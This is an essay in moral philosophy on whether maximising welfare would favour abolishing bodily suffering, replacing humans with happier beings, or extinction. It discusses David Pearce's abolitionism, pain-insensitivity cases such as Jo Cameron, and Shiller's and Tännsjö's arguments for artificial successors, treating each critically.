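# Whether maximising welfare would favour removing embodied suffering and the human condition

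## What a welfare measure is and what it might recommend removing

A welfare measure is a rule that scores outcomes by welfare, or well-being, which means how well lives go for those who live them. Economists use such measures to compare public policies, and moral philosophers use them to compare whole possible futures. A human body brings pain, illness, ageing and the fear of death, and on most measures these lower the score. This raises the moral question of whether someone trying to maximise the score would have to try to end these things. If the surest way to do so were to end human life, would maximising the score favour that too?

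Suppose a planner controls the long-run future of some population and must choose whichever of three programmes leads to the highest welfare score. The first alters human biology so that people go on living without suffering. The second gradually replaces people with beings who fare better. In the third, people stop having children and nobody succeeds them. All three eventually end human suffering. Which one scores highest depends on how the score is calculated, and the word "welfare" alone does little to specify that.

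### Five choices in the measure, and a sixth outside it

Whoever builds a welfare measure has to decide five things:

1. What counts as good for a person. Pleasure is one candidate, and getting what one wants is another.
2. Where the neutral level lies, meaning the point at which living is neither better nor worse for someone than not living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* has a clear case below that point: a person in terrible agony that will never let up has negative well-being, and a life worse for them than no life at all.
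3. How much suffering weighs against happiness. The two might count equally, or suffering might count for more, or happiness might count for nothing.
4. Whose lives count. Animals, future people and people who may never exist are the disputed cases.
5. How to combine the lives, for instance by adding them up, by taking an average, or by giving extra weight to the worst off.

If the lives are added together, a short calculation can include all five choices. Let *s* be the score for one year of one life, *z* the neutral level, and *k* the weight on suffering. A year above neutral adds *s* − *z* to the total, and a year below neutral subtracts *k* × (*z* − *s*). Suppose two people live for one year each, one at 8 and the other at 3, and neutral is 5. With *k* at 1, the total is 3 − 2 = 1. With *k* at 2, it is 3 − 4 = −1. A world with nobody in it scores 0, so these two years are better than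 an empty world when *k* is 1 but worse when *k* is 2. If neutral is 2 instead, both years count as good and *k* no longer affects the total.

Economists have already built a measure of this kind for everyday use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, defines a WELLBY (a wellbeing-adjusted life year) as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. The Centre for Economic Performance (CEP) at the London School of Economics reports that the British Treasury has adopted the unit in its Green Book, the official guidance on appraising policies, and puts its current value at £15,920 in 2024 prices. What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* explains that every person counts equally and every point on the scale is worth the same, so a step from 1 to 2 counts for as much as a step from 8 to 9. Whose lives count has been a practical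 problem even for this measure, which had no counterpart for children. Isaac Parkes, a researcher at CEP, has proposed one.

The definition of the WELLBY does not specify a neutral level, the point at which a life becomes no better than no life. Zero on the scale means the lowest possible satisfaction, which need not be the neutral level. This hardly matters for most policies, because a programme that lifts someone from 5 to 6 adds one point wherever the neutral level lies. It matters a great deal when the options include ending lives or starting new ones, because whole lives are then added to or removed from the total. The WELLBY may therefore give a planner no answer about such options, even though it works well for choosing between two clinics.

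Life satisfaction is also only one view of what is good for a person. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not they feel anything when they get it. Life-satisfaction theorists hold that welfare depends on how satisfied someone is with their life as a whole. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person in their own right, not just because they bring pleasure or the person wants them. The textbook division includes only three of these theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, a handbook chapter, criticises it for leaving out theories based on a person's satisfaction with their own life, which is what the Treasury's unit measures.

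A welfare measure alone does not tell the planner what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself, since someone could hold very exacting views about which lives are good and still forbid all interference with how other people live. Getting from a score to an instruction takes a further step. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, describes consequentialist theories as having two parts. Consequentialists first rank outcomes, then let the moral standing of an action rise with the rank of its outcome. Some require the best available outcome, while others accept one that is good enough. Maximising is thus a sixth choice, separate from the five that go into the measure. A health ministry can count WELLBYs without supposing that anyone has a duty to bring about the highest-scoring future.

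Utilitarianism is the best-known view that does take this step. Utilitarians hold, roughly, that we ought to do whatever brings about the most welfare overall, but the differences between versions of the view matter here. Total utilitarians hold that we ought to bring about the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, whoever has it, while negative utilitarians aim for the smallest sum of suffering. Simon Knutsson (2019) notes that the first version, which he calls traditional utilitarianism, gives positive and negative well-being equal weight, while the second gives positive well-being none.

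The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven separate claims in classic utilitarianism, including that only pleasure and pain matter, that the total matters rather than the average, that everyone's benefits count alike, and that we must bring about the best outcome. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a person can accept some and reject others. Someone who objects to the planner's second programme may be rejecting the view that only pleasure and pain matter, or adding up welfare across lives, or the duty to maximise. An argument that settles one of these disagreements may leave the others unresolved.

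### Four outcomes that people run together

Four futures in which nobody suffers would score the same on a measure that counts only suffering, which is probably one reason why people shift from one to another when discussing them. They would score differently on almost any other measure.

Abolition means changing the biology that produces suffering, so that lives continue without it. Its best-known advocate, the British philosopher David Pearce, describes the aim on HedWeb as abolishing the biological basis of all unpleasant experience, psychological as well as physical. He thinks social reform and economic growth are admirable but not enough, because better surroundings cannot raise people's mood above a limit set by their genes. If abolition works, people lose the capacity to feel bad but keep their friends, their work and their dealings with the real world.

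A life of simulated pleasure also keeps people alive and free of suffering. The standard example is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. People plugged into it believe that they are winning Nobel prizes or spending an evening with friends, and enjoy it exactly as much as the real thing, but they have no real friends and achieve nothing. A cruder method is wireheading, the direct electrical stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Critics of abolition sometimes equate it with wireheading, but Pearce does not. In a set of slides, he calls the uniform bliss of wireheading "a recipe for stasis", and adds that natural selection would work against it, since wireheads would not want to raise children. His alternative is to recalibrate the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people's mood to drift back to its usual level after good or bad events. The first of the five choices determines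 whether a measure can distinguish abolition from the machine. A hedonist who treats pleasure as a sensation has trouble finding a difference between them, while a desire theorist can point out that most people want actual friends.

Replacement means ending human life, suddenly or over generations, so that beings with higher welfare live instead. In Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case, someone can kill every human, or every sentient being, and replace them with genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines, making the future sum of well-being greater, though possibly only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of humans stepping down in favour of happier beings, but Knutsson knows of no passage in which he defends killing anyone to bring this about, and thinks he may mean a peaceful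 and gradual handover. Unlike abolition, either kind of replacement can raise measured welfare without making any existing person better off.

Extinction without replacement means an end to human life, or to all sentient life, with nobody living afterwards. For a negative utilitarian, no world is better than an empty one, because an empty world contains no suffering. A total utilitarian would prefer an empty world only if the future would otherwise hold more suffering than happiness. Knutsson observes that a total utilitarian could also favour a replacement that brought far more happiness and somewhat more suffering, which a negative utilitarian would have to oppose.

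### Suffering is one thing and limitation another

The planner's question also combines two targets, embodied suffering and the human condition. Embodied suffering is the suffering that comes with having a living body, such as pain, illness, grief and dread of dying. The human condition is the set of limits that human lives share, which are mortality, vulnerability, bodily need, dependence on others and limited powers. These limits cause much of the suffering, but either could exist without the other. A person might live eighty years without pain and die asleep, while an immortal might be in pain for ever and be far worse off than any mortal. Someone could sensibly want to remove the fear of death but not death itself, or the reverse.

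Pearce wants both, but as distinct aims. Ludwig Raal, introducing an interview with him, lists superlongevity, superintelligence and "above all, superhappiness". Only the last of these, which is given priority, is about suffering. Even being vulnerable need not involve pain. In his slides, Pearce gives the example of robots, which respond to damaging stimuli but, in his view, feel no pain.

On a hedonist measure, a limit matters only through the pain it causes or the pleasure it prevents. Painless death is still a loss, because the person would have had more pleasant years, but a hedonist who adds up happiness across lives can offset that loss by having someone equally happy live instead. Some consequentialists, drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, count capabilities (what people are able to do and be) alongside happiness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that disabilities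 then count as bad whether or not they cause pain. A planner using that measure would have a reason to remove even limits that trouble nobody. But some limits may be part of the goods people care about most. A constitutive good cannot exist without a certain condition because that condition is part of what it is, as risk is part of courage. If there are many such goods, removing the limits would lower the welfare score, even if nobody missed what was lost.

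### Going extinct and being extinct

Two of the planner's three programmes end with no humans, so it matters what would be bad about that. Going extinct is a process, and being extinct is the state that follows it. Similarly, a person may fear dying but feel calm about being dead. Very different processes can lead to the same state of extinction. A pandemic that killed everyone would be horrifying, while a worldwide decision to have no children might involve no killing, although the last people alive could be lonely and wretched.

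Some philosophers think that only the process of going extinct matters. If nobody suffers and no life ends early, they see nothing to regret, since nobody is left to be harmed by humanity's absence. Others think that being extinct is bad too, perhaps much worse than the process, because of everything it rules out. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought universal celibacy would be the greatest conceivable crime. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, since only the second war prevents all later generations. In 1983, Carl Sagan had estimated that about 500 trillion people would live in the future if humanity lasted another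 ten million years, with a steady population and lifetimes of a century. A few philosophers think that being extinct would be better than carrying on, though most of them still condemn violent ways of getting there. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction if it happens because people stop having children, but not if it happens through killing.

Disagreement over what "humanity" means makes this debate harder to follow. The paper *‘Humanity’* argues that whether and how we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about humans. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving great weight to the far future, use "human" to include any descendants with a moral status at least comparable to ours, even non-biological ones. A complete handover to machines with that status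 would not be human extinction in their sense, though it would be in the ordinary biological sense. Two people can therefore both say they oppose extinction and disagree entirely about the planner's second programme, so it is worth asking each time who, if anyone, lives afterwards.

There are five main positions on what the planner should do. Abolitionists would keep sentient life but engineer the suffering out of it. Advocates of replacement would replace humans with beings who fare better. Some who put the prevention of suffering first would prefer sentient life to end without being replaced. Defenders of human limits hold that mortality, vulnerability and dependence make possible much of what is good in a human life, so a future without them would be poorer. Conservatives about existing value hold that we have reason to keep people and things that already have value, even when we could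 replace them with something better.

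## The case for engineering suffering out of life

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would end suffering in every sentient creature, and that the world's last unpleasant experience would be "a precisely dateable event". He gave a shorter version of the argument in his talk *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), available on his website HedWeb, and defended much the same view in Raal's interview *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025).

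### Pearce's argument

Pearce argues that pain, fear, jealousy and low mood evolved because animals that had them left more offspring. An anxious animal may be miserable and still outbreed a calm one, so the fact that suffering helped our ancestors reproduce gives us no reason to think it is good for the creature that suffers.

Pearce then argues that attempts to end suffering through better circumstances alone will always fail because of the hedonic treadmill. He cites twin studies which suggest that the set-point to which a person's mood returns is partly heritable, and research which suggests that people paralysed in an accident are typically about as happy six months later as they were before it. He concludes that even eternal youth and unlimited wealth would not, on average, make life feel much better than it did for hunter-gatherers.

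This step is the weakest as Pearce states it. If the set-point is only partly heritable, circumstances may still matter a lot. He concedes that prolonged, uncontrollable stress can lower the set-point, so sparing people that stress should keep it higher. He also admits that the comparison with hunter-gatherers is hard to prove. But he needs only the weaker premise that some suffering would remain after the best social reform, which is easy to believe for anyone who has known a depressed person with a comfortable life.

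Next, Pearce argues we can change the biology. He considers electrodes, drugs and genes, and prefers genes because he would rather people were born with a high set-point than took medicine for life. His examples are hyperthymic people, who are exceedingly happy by ordinary standards without being manic. He describes them as energetic, creative and able to respond appropriately to what happens around them. He expects most parents would choose a high set-point for their future children if they could.

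He has mixed feelings about progress so far. He was elated when the first gene-edited babies were born in 2018, but China then froze the work. American companies now offer to screen embryos for IQ, but he told Raal that none yet selects for pain thresholds or mood. Critics think he takes the risks too lightly. Renstrom (2018), in *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, points to a 2015 Chinese experiment in which editing human embryos caused many unintended mutations.

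Pearce intends the moral step of his argument to persuade people who are not utilitarians. Someone with a hand on a hot stove knows without argument that agony is bad. Pearce says nothing is special about that person, so agony is just as bad when anyone else feels it. He accepts that art, friendship and justice matter too, but observes that people in agony set them aside until the agony stops. He wants us to treat everyone's suffering as urgently as our own.

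That argument is strong for agony but much weaker for disappointment or boredom, which seldom make anyone set aside the rest of life. Pearce nevertheless wants to abolish all experience below "hedonic zero", the line between unpleasant and pleasant. *Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, an anonymous academic's critique that Pearce hosts, proposes a more limited "Abolitionism light", which would end despair and unbearable suffering but keep whatever pain people need to look after themselves.

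Pearce extends the argument to other animals because he thinks a pig can suffer as much as a toddler. He expects meat grown from cells to replace animal farming. For wild animals, he proposes controlling their numbers with contraception and changing the genomes of vertebrates. He has since added gene drives, engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

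### Signalling without suffering

An obvious objection is that pain is useful. Pearce agrees that it is, but argues that "information-sensitive gradients of bliss" could serve the same purpose. He suggested to Raal that today's range of feeling might run from −10 to +10, and he imagines engineering people whose range runs from +70 to +100. A burn or a failure would sharply reduce their well-being, but they would still feel wonderful.

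Simple arithmetic shows why this might work. If every level of feeling *h* on today's scale of −10 to +10 became 85 + 1.5*h*, the new scale would run from 70 to 100. If touching a hot stove now takes someone from +4 to −8, it would then take them from 91 to 73. Experiences would keep their order from worst to best, and the gaps between them would keep their relative sizes, so someone who acted only on such comparisons would behave the same way on either scale. Constant maximal pleasure would erase these comparisons, because a person always at 100 would feel no difference between touching a hot stove and lying in bed.

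Behaviour would therefore stay the same while the welfare score rose enormously. But Pearce has to assume that the zero point, below which experiences are unpleasant, depends on how an experience feels in itself and not only on how it compares with what one is used to. If a drop in welfare hurts because it is a drop, someone who goes from 91 to 73 may still suffer, and the new scale would be the old one with different numbers.

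He also needs people to act quickly on the fall. People leave a good party for a better one, but usually without hurrying. Renstrom quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asks why evolution gave animals searing agony instead of a painless "little red flag" in the brain, and answers that they might overrule the flag when they wanted something else badly enough. Renstrom takes this as evidence against abolition. But Dawkins is explaining why natural selection produced agony, and he isn't addressing whether a painless alarm could work if someone designed it. A designer could make the alarm impossible to overrule, though a parent could then no longer choose to endure burns to carry a child out of a fire.

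Pearce also suggests replacing pain with implants or prostheses that respond to damage without any feeling. In Power's *The End of Suffering*, a 2006 magazine article, the philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that some other system might pull a hand off a stove. He thinks psychological suffering is a much harder case, because every emotion has a natural function and we could easily remove something we needed. He thinks abolishing suffering is feasible in the long term, but only if people first become much wiser.

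### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and their lives are the nearest thing we have to a test of living without it. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) reports on three families in northern Pakistan and traces the condition to mutations that disable SCN9A, a gene for a sodium channel found in pain-sensing nerve cells. The research was prompted by a ten-year-old street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died at about fourteen, after jumping off the roof of a house, before the researchers could examine him.

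*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three Bedouin girls with the condition, aged 15, 5 and 3. The girls had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. People discovered one girl's broken shoulder only because it swelled, and noticed another's broken shin because she limped. Yet all three could feel a light touch or the prick of a pin. According to MedlinePlus' *Channelopathy-associated congenital insensitivity to pain*, a US government summary, people with the condition can tell hot from cold but can't feel that a drink is burning their tongue, and they may die younger than other people.

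Information alone is clearly not enough to prevent injury, at least in small children. The girls could sense much about what was touching them, but they had no unpleasant feeling to make them stop hurting themselves. This does not refute Pearce, because SCN9A mutations remove pain without replacing it, so none of these children felt a steep drop in well-being when they bit their tongues. Their injuries show how much harm a substitute for pain would have to prevent, but not whether drops from a high level of well-being could prevent it.

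Other people can provide some of the protection that pain normally gives. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with SCN9A mutations can live longer if they get careful medical attention. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman whose doctors recognised her condition when she was seven. In childhood she had burns, fairly minor fractures and injuries to her eyes and tongue, but she had no other notable medical history until she gave birth.

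A related disorder, which also stops people sweating, used to kill nearly 20 per cent of affected children before the age of three. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (January 2026) attributes a considerable improvement to early diagnosis and close monitoring. Some of these deaths had little to do with the inability to feel pain, since children who cannot sweat can die of overheating. The figures are also uncertain. The same paper estimates that one person in 125 million has the disorder, while *Improved Outcomes in Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2025) puts it at one in 25,000.

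Published cases may exaggerate the danger of painlessness. *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain*, a 2025 case report, lists infected wounds, accidental self-mutilation and repeated fractures as the usual early signs, so doctors will tend to miss people who feel no pain but avoid these injuries. Doctors may also miss children who die before diagnosis, which would make the published cases understate the danger, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

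Animals would be harder to protect. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two littermates that did not react to painful stimuli and suffered fractures and burns. Wild fish, unlike dogs, have no owners to look after them. Pearce expects most surviving wildlife to live in closely managed parks, and his proposal for animals probably depends on that.

### Jo Cameron

One Scottish woman's life looks far more encouraging for abolitionists. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes Jo Cameron, without naming her, as fit, talkative and happy. After a normally very painful hand operation at 66, the only painkiller she took was paracetamol. She said that she often smelled her own burning flesh before noticing a burn, and that very hot chillies gave her mouth a "pleasant glow". She scored the lowest possible on standard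 anxiety and depression questionnaires, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident.

She had also worn out a hip without feeling it, and surgeons replaced it when she was 65. She had scars on her arms and hands, and often forgot words halfway through a sentence.

Cameron's body is slow to break down anandamide, a substance it makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The enzyme FAAH breaks anandamide down, and she has a common variant of the FAAH gene that makes the enzyme less active. She also lacks a small stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Habib and colleagues found about 70 per cent more anandamide in her blood than in the blood of four other people. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and is partly insensitive to pain. Her mother and daughter do not have the deletion and seem to feel pain normally.

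Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, looked for the mechanism behind Cameron's insensitivity to pain. When they cut the same stretch of DNA out of one of the two copies in human kidney cells, the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half. The deletion removes a sequence that boosts the gene, and it also lets chemical tags build up on the gene's control region and switch it down. They then compared Cameron's skin cells with those of four other women. More than 1,100 genes differed in activity by a factor of over two. One of these, BDNF, which is linked to mood, was about ten times as active in Cameron's cells. They do not know whether the same is true in her brain.

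There is now fairly good evidence that the deletion lowers FAAH. It is much less certain that low FAAH explains Cameron's happiness, because many people with ordinary FAAH genes are cheerful and she may have been one of them anyway. Animal experiments suggest that losing FAAH reduces anxiety and pain, although mice bred without it can still feel pain. No drug that blocks the enzyme has reached clinical use as a painkiller, and a large trial in people with arthritic knees failed. Another such drug caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial, which researchers later traced to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

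Cameron raised two children and reached old age in good spirits, which refutes the claim that nobody could function with so little pain and fear. But her case doesn't show how often people like her would come to harm. Doctors noticed her when she had hand surgery at 66, and they would have missed someone with the same genes who had died in a fall at fourteen. She is also not an example of Pearce's gradients. Habib and colleagues did not measure whether her well-being dipped when she burned herself, and if it did, the dip was too faint to make her move her hand.

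Pearce often compares abolition to surgical anaesthesia, which some people opposed on religious grounds for little more than fifteen years. But a patient under anaesthetic has a surgeon and an anaesthetist watching for damage. People who lived their whole lives without pain would need an equally reliable way to detect damage, which Cameron lacked.

### Fitting emotions and the need for contrast

Suppose a woman's brother dies and she feels nothing unpleasant. She arranges the funeral, looks after his children and goes back to work. Many people would think something had gone wrong, even though she did everything that needed doing. An emotion is fitting when it represents its object accurately, so fear fits danger and grief fits the loss of someone who mattered. On this view, grief is a way of taking in what has happened, and a planner who removed it would cut people off from part of the truth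 about their lives, however well they coped.

Pearce answers that we can keep the "functional analogues" of pain, anxiety, guilt and even depression without their present "nasty raw feels". The bereaved woman might fall from 91 to 73 and stay there for months. She would dwell on her brother, lose interest in other things and regard his death as the worst thing that had ever happened to her.

This reply seems to work better for fear than for grief. Fear mostly serves to get us away from danger, and a steep enough fall in well-being might do that, but in grief there is nothing to get away from. A critic can say that a mourner who feels better at the graveside than anyone now feels at a wedding has not really taken in her loss. Pearce can reply that she is at the lowest point of her life, and that grief is no more than this for anyone. No experiment would settle their disagreement over whether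 a fitting response has to be unpleasant or only far worse than usual.

Even if the critic is right, the objection justifies keeping only a small part of existing suffering. Chronic back pain is not a fitting response to anything, and neither is depression that begins for no reason. Some fitting grief may also be more than anyone should have to bear, particularly if it lasts for decades.

Pearce thinks most resistance to abolishing suffering comes from status quo bias. He asks us to imagine meeting an alien civilisation whose members have known only gradients of bliss, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would urge them to bring suffering back. He is probably right, but we might hesitate to inflict grief on the aliens and still think they were missing something. People are also wary of engineered happiness for themselves. Power cites a BBC poll in which 72 per cent said they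 would refuse a legal drug that made them happy without side effects, even though 81 per cent wanted the government to put happiness before wealth.

Renstrom raises the other common objection, that sadness makes happiness more powerful. She asks whether happiness would still be happiness if it were everyone's default state. Pearce told Raal it would be absurd to tell people who have been depressed or in pain all their lives that they are not really suffering because they have nothing to compare it with. He sees no reason why happiness should need a contrast if misery does not. The woman described in *Case Report* gives his view a little support. She developed nerve pain after childbirth and readily called it pain, though she had never felt the ordinary kind.

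This is a good answer to the claim that pleasure is impossible without suffering, but a less complete answer to the milder claim that contrast makes pleasure sweeter, as most people have found after a cold walk. Pearce responds to the milder claim by offering a contrast between +70 and +100, which is wider than the whole of today's range. That should satisfy anyone who wants contrast for the sake of pleasure, so those who still insist on misery must want it for another reason, perhaps because they think suffering builds character or gives life meaning.

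The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton told Power that he expects societies of driven people, who sacrifice happiness for wealth or status, to overwhelm any society that made its citizens perfectly happy. Pearce replies that very happy people are more assertive and harder to dominate, and mentions subordinate rats that stopped giving way to others while on Prozac. Charlton accepts that happy people can be driven, but still thinks that a society willing to trade some happiness for more drive would win. If he is right, the abolition of suffering might last only if nearly everyone agreed to it.

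### How much of the human condition would remain

Abolition in its basic form would leave most of the human condition in place. People would still die, need food, depend on one another and have limited powers. They would be as vulnerable to injury as before, or more so if the signals that replaced pain worked badly. The unpleasantness of these limits would disappear, including the pain of illness and the dread of death. People could also keep most of their preferences. To use Pearce's example, someone who likes Mozart more than Beethoven could keep that preference while enjoying both far more.

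Pearce would go much further. He wants to end ageing and would also like to rewrite many of our preferences, because he thinks evolution left us with a taste for status and domination, but he calls this rewriting optional. He now speaks of phasing out *involuntary* suffering, which would let people keep their own sadness if they wanted it. The anonymous critic suspects this is partly tactical, since Pearce also predicts that all suffering will disappear.

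Some planners would go further than abolishing suffering. In the 2007 talk Pearce called abolition "Bentham plus biotechnology" and said that all classical utilitarians should support it. But he told Raal that classical utilitarianism seems to require converting all matter and energy into whatever produces the purest bliss, which is far more drastic. He would accept a compromise in which a civilisation of very happy people survives, surrounded by vast expanses of this material. On a measure that simply adds up pleasure, even this compromise would fall short of the maximum, because the matter in the civilisation could be producing more bliss without the people.

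## The case for replacing humans with beings who fare better

A strict total utilitarian could not accept Pearce's compromise. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, described a problem of this kind, the "Replacement Argument", which had helped turn many philosophers against the view. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone now alive and replace them with equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived. Total happiness minus suffering would not change, so a total utilitarian could not object.

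A total utilitarian would have to approve of killing everyone and replacing them with slightly happier beings, as in Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth. Knutsson also describes a Suboptimal Paradise, where nobody suffers but someone could still increase total welfare by killing and replacing everyone. So abolishing suffering would not make people safe from replacement, because a slightly happier population would always have greater total welfare.

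Utilitarians usually reply that killing everyone is very unlikely to be the best option in practice, or that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating. Knutsson answers that utilitarianism would still make the killing right whenever it was the best option, and that a dictator whose choices affect vast amounts of well-being is a strong candidate for someone who ought to calculate. Pluhar (1990), in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights*, examined several attempts to escape the problem, including one that made room for moral rights within utilitarianism, and concluded that none worked.

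Jamieson's case is an objection to total utilitarianism. It supports replacement only for someone who would rather accept the killing than give up the theory. People who defend replacement tend to leave out the killing.

### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should eventually let artificial beings take our place. He does not assume that utilitarianism is true. His argument has six steps:

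1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, happiness and the ability to love.
2. We can fairly easily leave out the faults that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. We should not make ourselves better off at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.
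4. Anyone who accepts step 3 should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. It tells us to improve the well-being of future generations greatly when we can do so at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, again even if our choice affects who will exist.
5. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support better artificial lives more efficiently.
6. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

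He concludes that once we can design such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the resources. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Most people already accept step 3 when they think about climate change. It seems wrong to overheat the planet for our own gain, even though the victims would not have existed under a different policy, because different people would have met and had children. Shiller doesn't try to explain why this is wrong, but he asks how anyone could accept a duty not to harm future generations and deny a duty to benefit them.

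One answer is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Shiller doubts this distinction because he thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending harm and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions. Another answer is that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it. But when our choices determine who will exist, we don't lower any particular future person's well-being. We choose between a group of people who fare worse and a different group who fare better, and a duty not to choose the worse-off group looks much like a duty to choose the better-off one.

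Shiller also points out that most policies with large effects on the future will do some harm and some good. If harms counted and benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any of them. But this doesn't show that we have reason to create benefits for their own sake, as his argument requires, because benefits might count only by offsetting harms. A couple may think the joys of a child's life will make up for its sorrows, and so feel free to have the child, without thinking they have a duty to.

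Shiller's point about identity is more persuasive, at least when the number of future beings is fixed. He compares his view with Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason why the child must be biological.

If artificial beings need fewer resources than humans, the planet can support more of them. Suppose it has 100 units of resources a year. A human uses 10 and has a welfare score of 3 above neutral, while an artificial being uses 2 and also scores 3. The planet can then support ten humans with a total score of 30, or fifty artificial beings with a total of 150. A total utilitarian would favour replacement here. Someone who cared about average welfare would see no reason for it, and Shiller's thesis would not apply either, since he requires the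 new lives to be significantly better than ours. If each artificial being scored 9, the average would rise too. Because of this requirement, his case can appeal to people who don't think a larger population is better in itself.

### What Shiller does not recommend

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people, and he does not want anyone to commit suicide. Artificial children might replace human ones within a generation, or each human generation might be much smaller than the last. He says the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial descendants. He takes no position on whether we have a strict obligation to do this, and he allows that people may have a right to go on having human children. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species.

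Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes Shiller's conclusion without these limits and classes it as "pro-extinctionism". Torres also accuses people with such views of misleading the public when they say they oppose human extinction, because they object only to extinction without successors. That accusation doesn't fit Shiller, who openly says that humans should go extinct.

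His limits make the plan hard to carry out. If people remain free to have human children and many want them, humanity will not die out, so almost everyone must agree to the plan for several generations.

Step 6 may also underestimate what people would lose. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons for prolonging our species come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. Shiller compares attachment to one's species with bias towards one's own race or sex. But a woman who had hoped for grandchildren loses something when there are none, and a welfare measure has to count her loss even if her hope was biased. Shiller could answer that only a few generations would suffer this loss, while every later generation would benefit. Handfield himself expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour an earlier end to the species.

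### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that human imperfections make our lives better, because accomplishing difficult things is valuable and only beings with limits can do it. He grants much of this, saying that our lives might be happy but meaningless if we could have whatever we wanted whenever we wanted it.

But he replies that artificial beings could be imperfect too. Their designers could make them mortal, give them gambling problems, or make them so insecure that they usually fail in their search for romantic love. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the human lifespan and our particular mixture of pain and obstacles were the best possible. We don't teach our children to mismanage money so that they will value financial stability more later.

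This is a strong reply to anyone who values limits for what they add to a life, because a designer could give artificial beings as many limits as would benefit them. One possible gap, which Shiller notices, is that overcoming limits we impose on ourselves may be worth less than overcoming limits that come from outside. He can reply that artificial beings would not have chosen their limits, so theirs come from outside as well. Still, someone who learned that her makers had planned her failures for her benefit might feel that the challenges in her life had been contrived.

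Another objection is that we could improve humans instead, as Pearce proposes. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to create new beings than to repair human bodies, which nobody designed to be repaired. Genes and environment interact in complicated ways, so removing one fault may create others. Even perfected humans would need farmland and living space, which artificial beings might not need.

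It is hard to know whether Shiller is right about which would be easier. The point about farmland matters most to people who want as many good lives as possible. Someone who mainly wants future lives to go well could be satisfied with a smaller population of improved humans. Abolitionists can choose this option and still accept both of Shiller's principles.

The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, so we should preserve ourselves as we preserve gorillas and blue whales. Shiller replies that designers could create far more variety than there is among humans, and that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to add variety. He also says that an artificial population might need only part of the Earth, leaving the rest to return to its natural state. This is hard to reconcile with a footnote in which he finds it about equally plausible that we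 should also replace all animal life to end the suffering of wild animals.

His last reply is that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. This may satisfy someone who only wants the species preserved, but it means conceding that most of the benefits of replacement are available without extinction.

### Successors and super-beneficiaries

Tännsjö reaches a similar conclusion from the way generations succeed one another. In a 2016 Swedish newspaper article, which Knutsson translates in part, he says it is good for the old to step down for people who can see the world with fresh eyes. He asks why we should not also step down for beings who were wiser, more peaceful and had a greater appetite for life, if we could replace humans with them. He expects genetically improved people to come first and artificial intelligences later, until we can imagine a starry sky where "each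 light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot".

The comparison is attractive but imperfect, because the old have to die anyway, at least for now, whereas a species could last for millions of years more. In *Who Cares?* (2021), Tännsjö also argues that we should go to great lengths to rescue human civilisation, even if we have to endure a global despotism for a while. This is consistent with his hope for successors to humanity if they could come only from a surviving civilisation.

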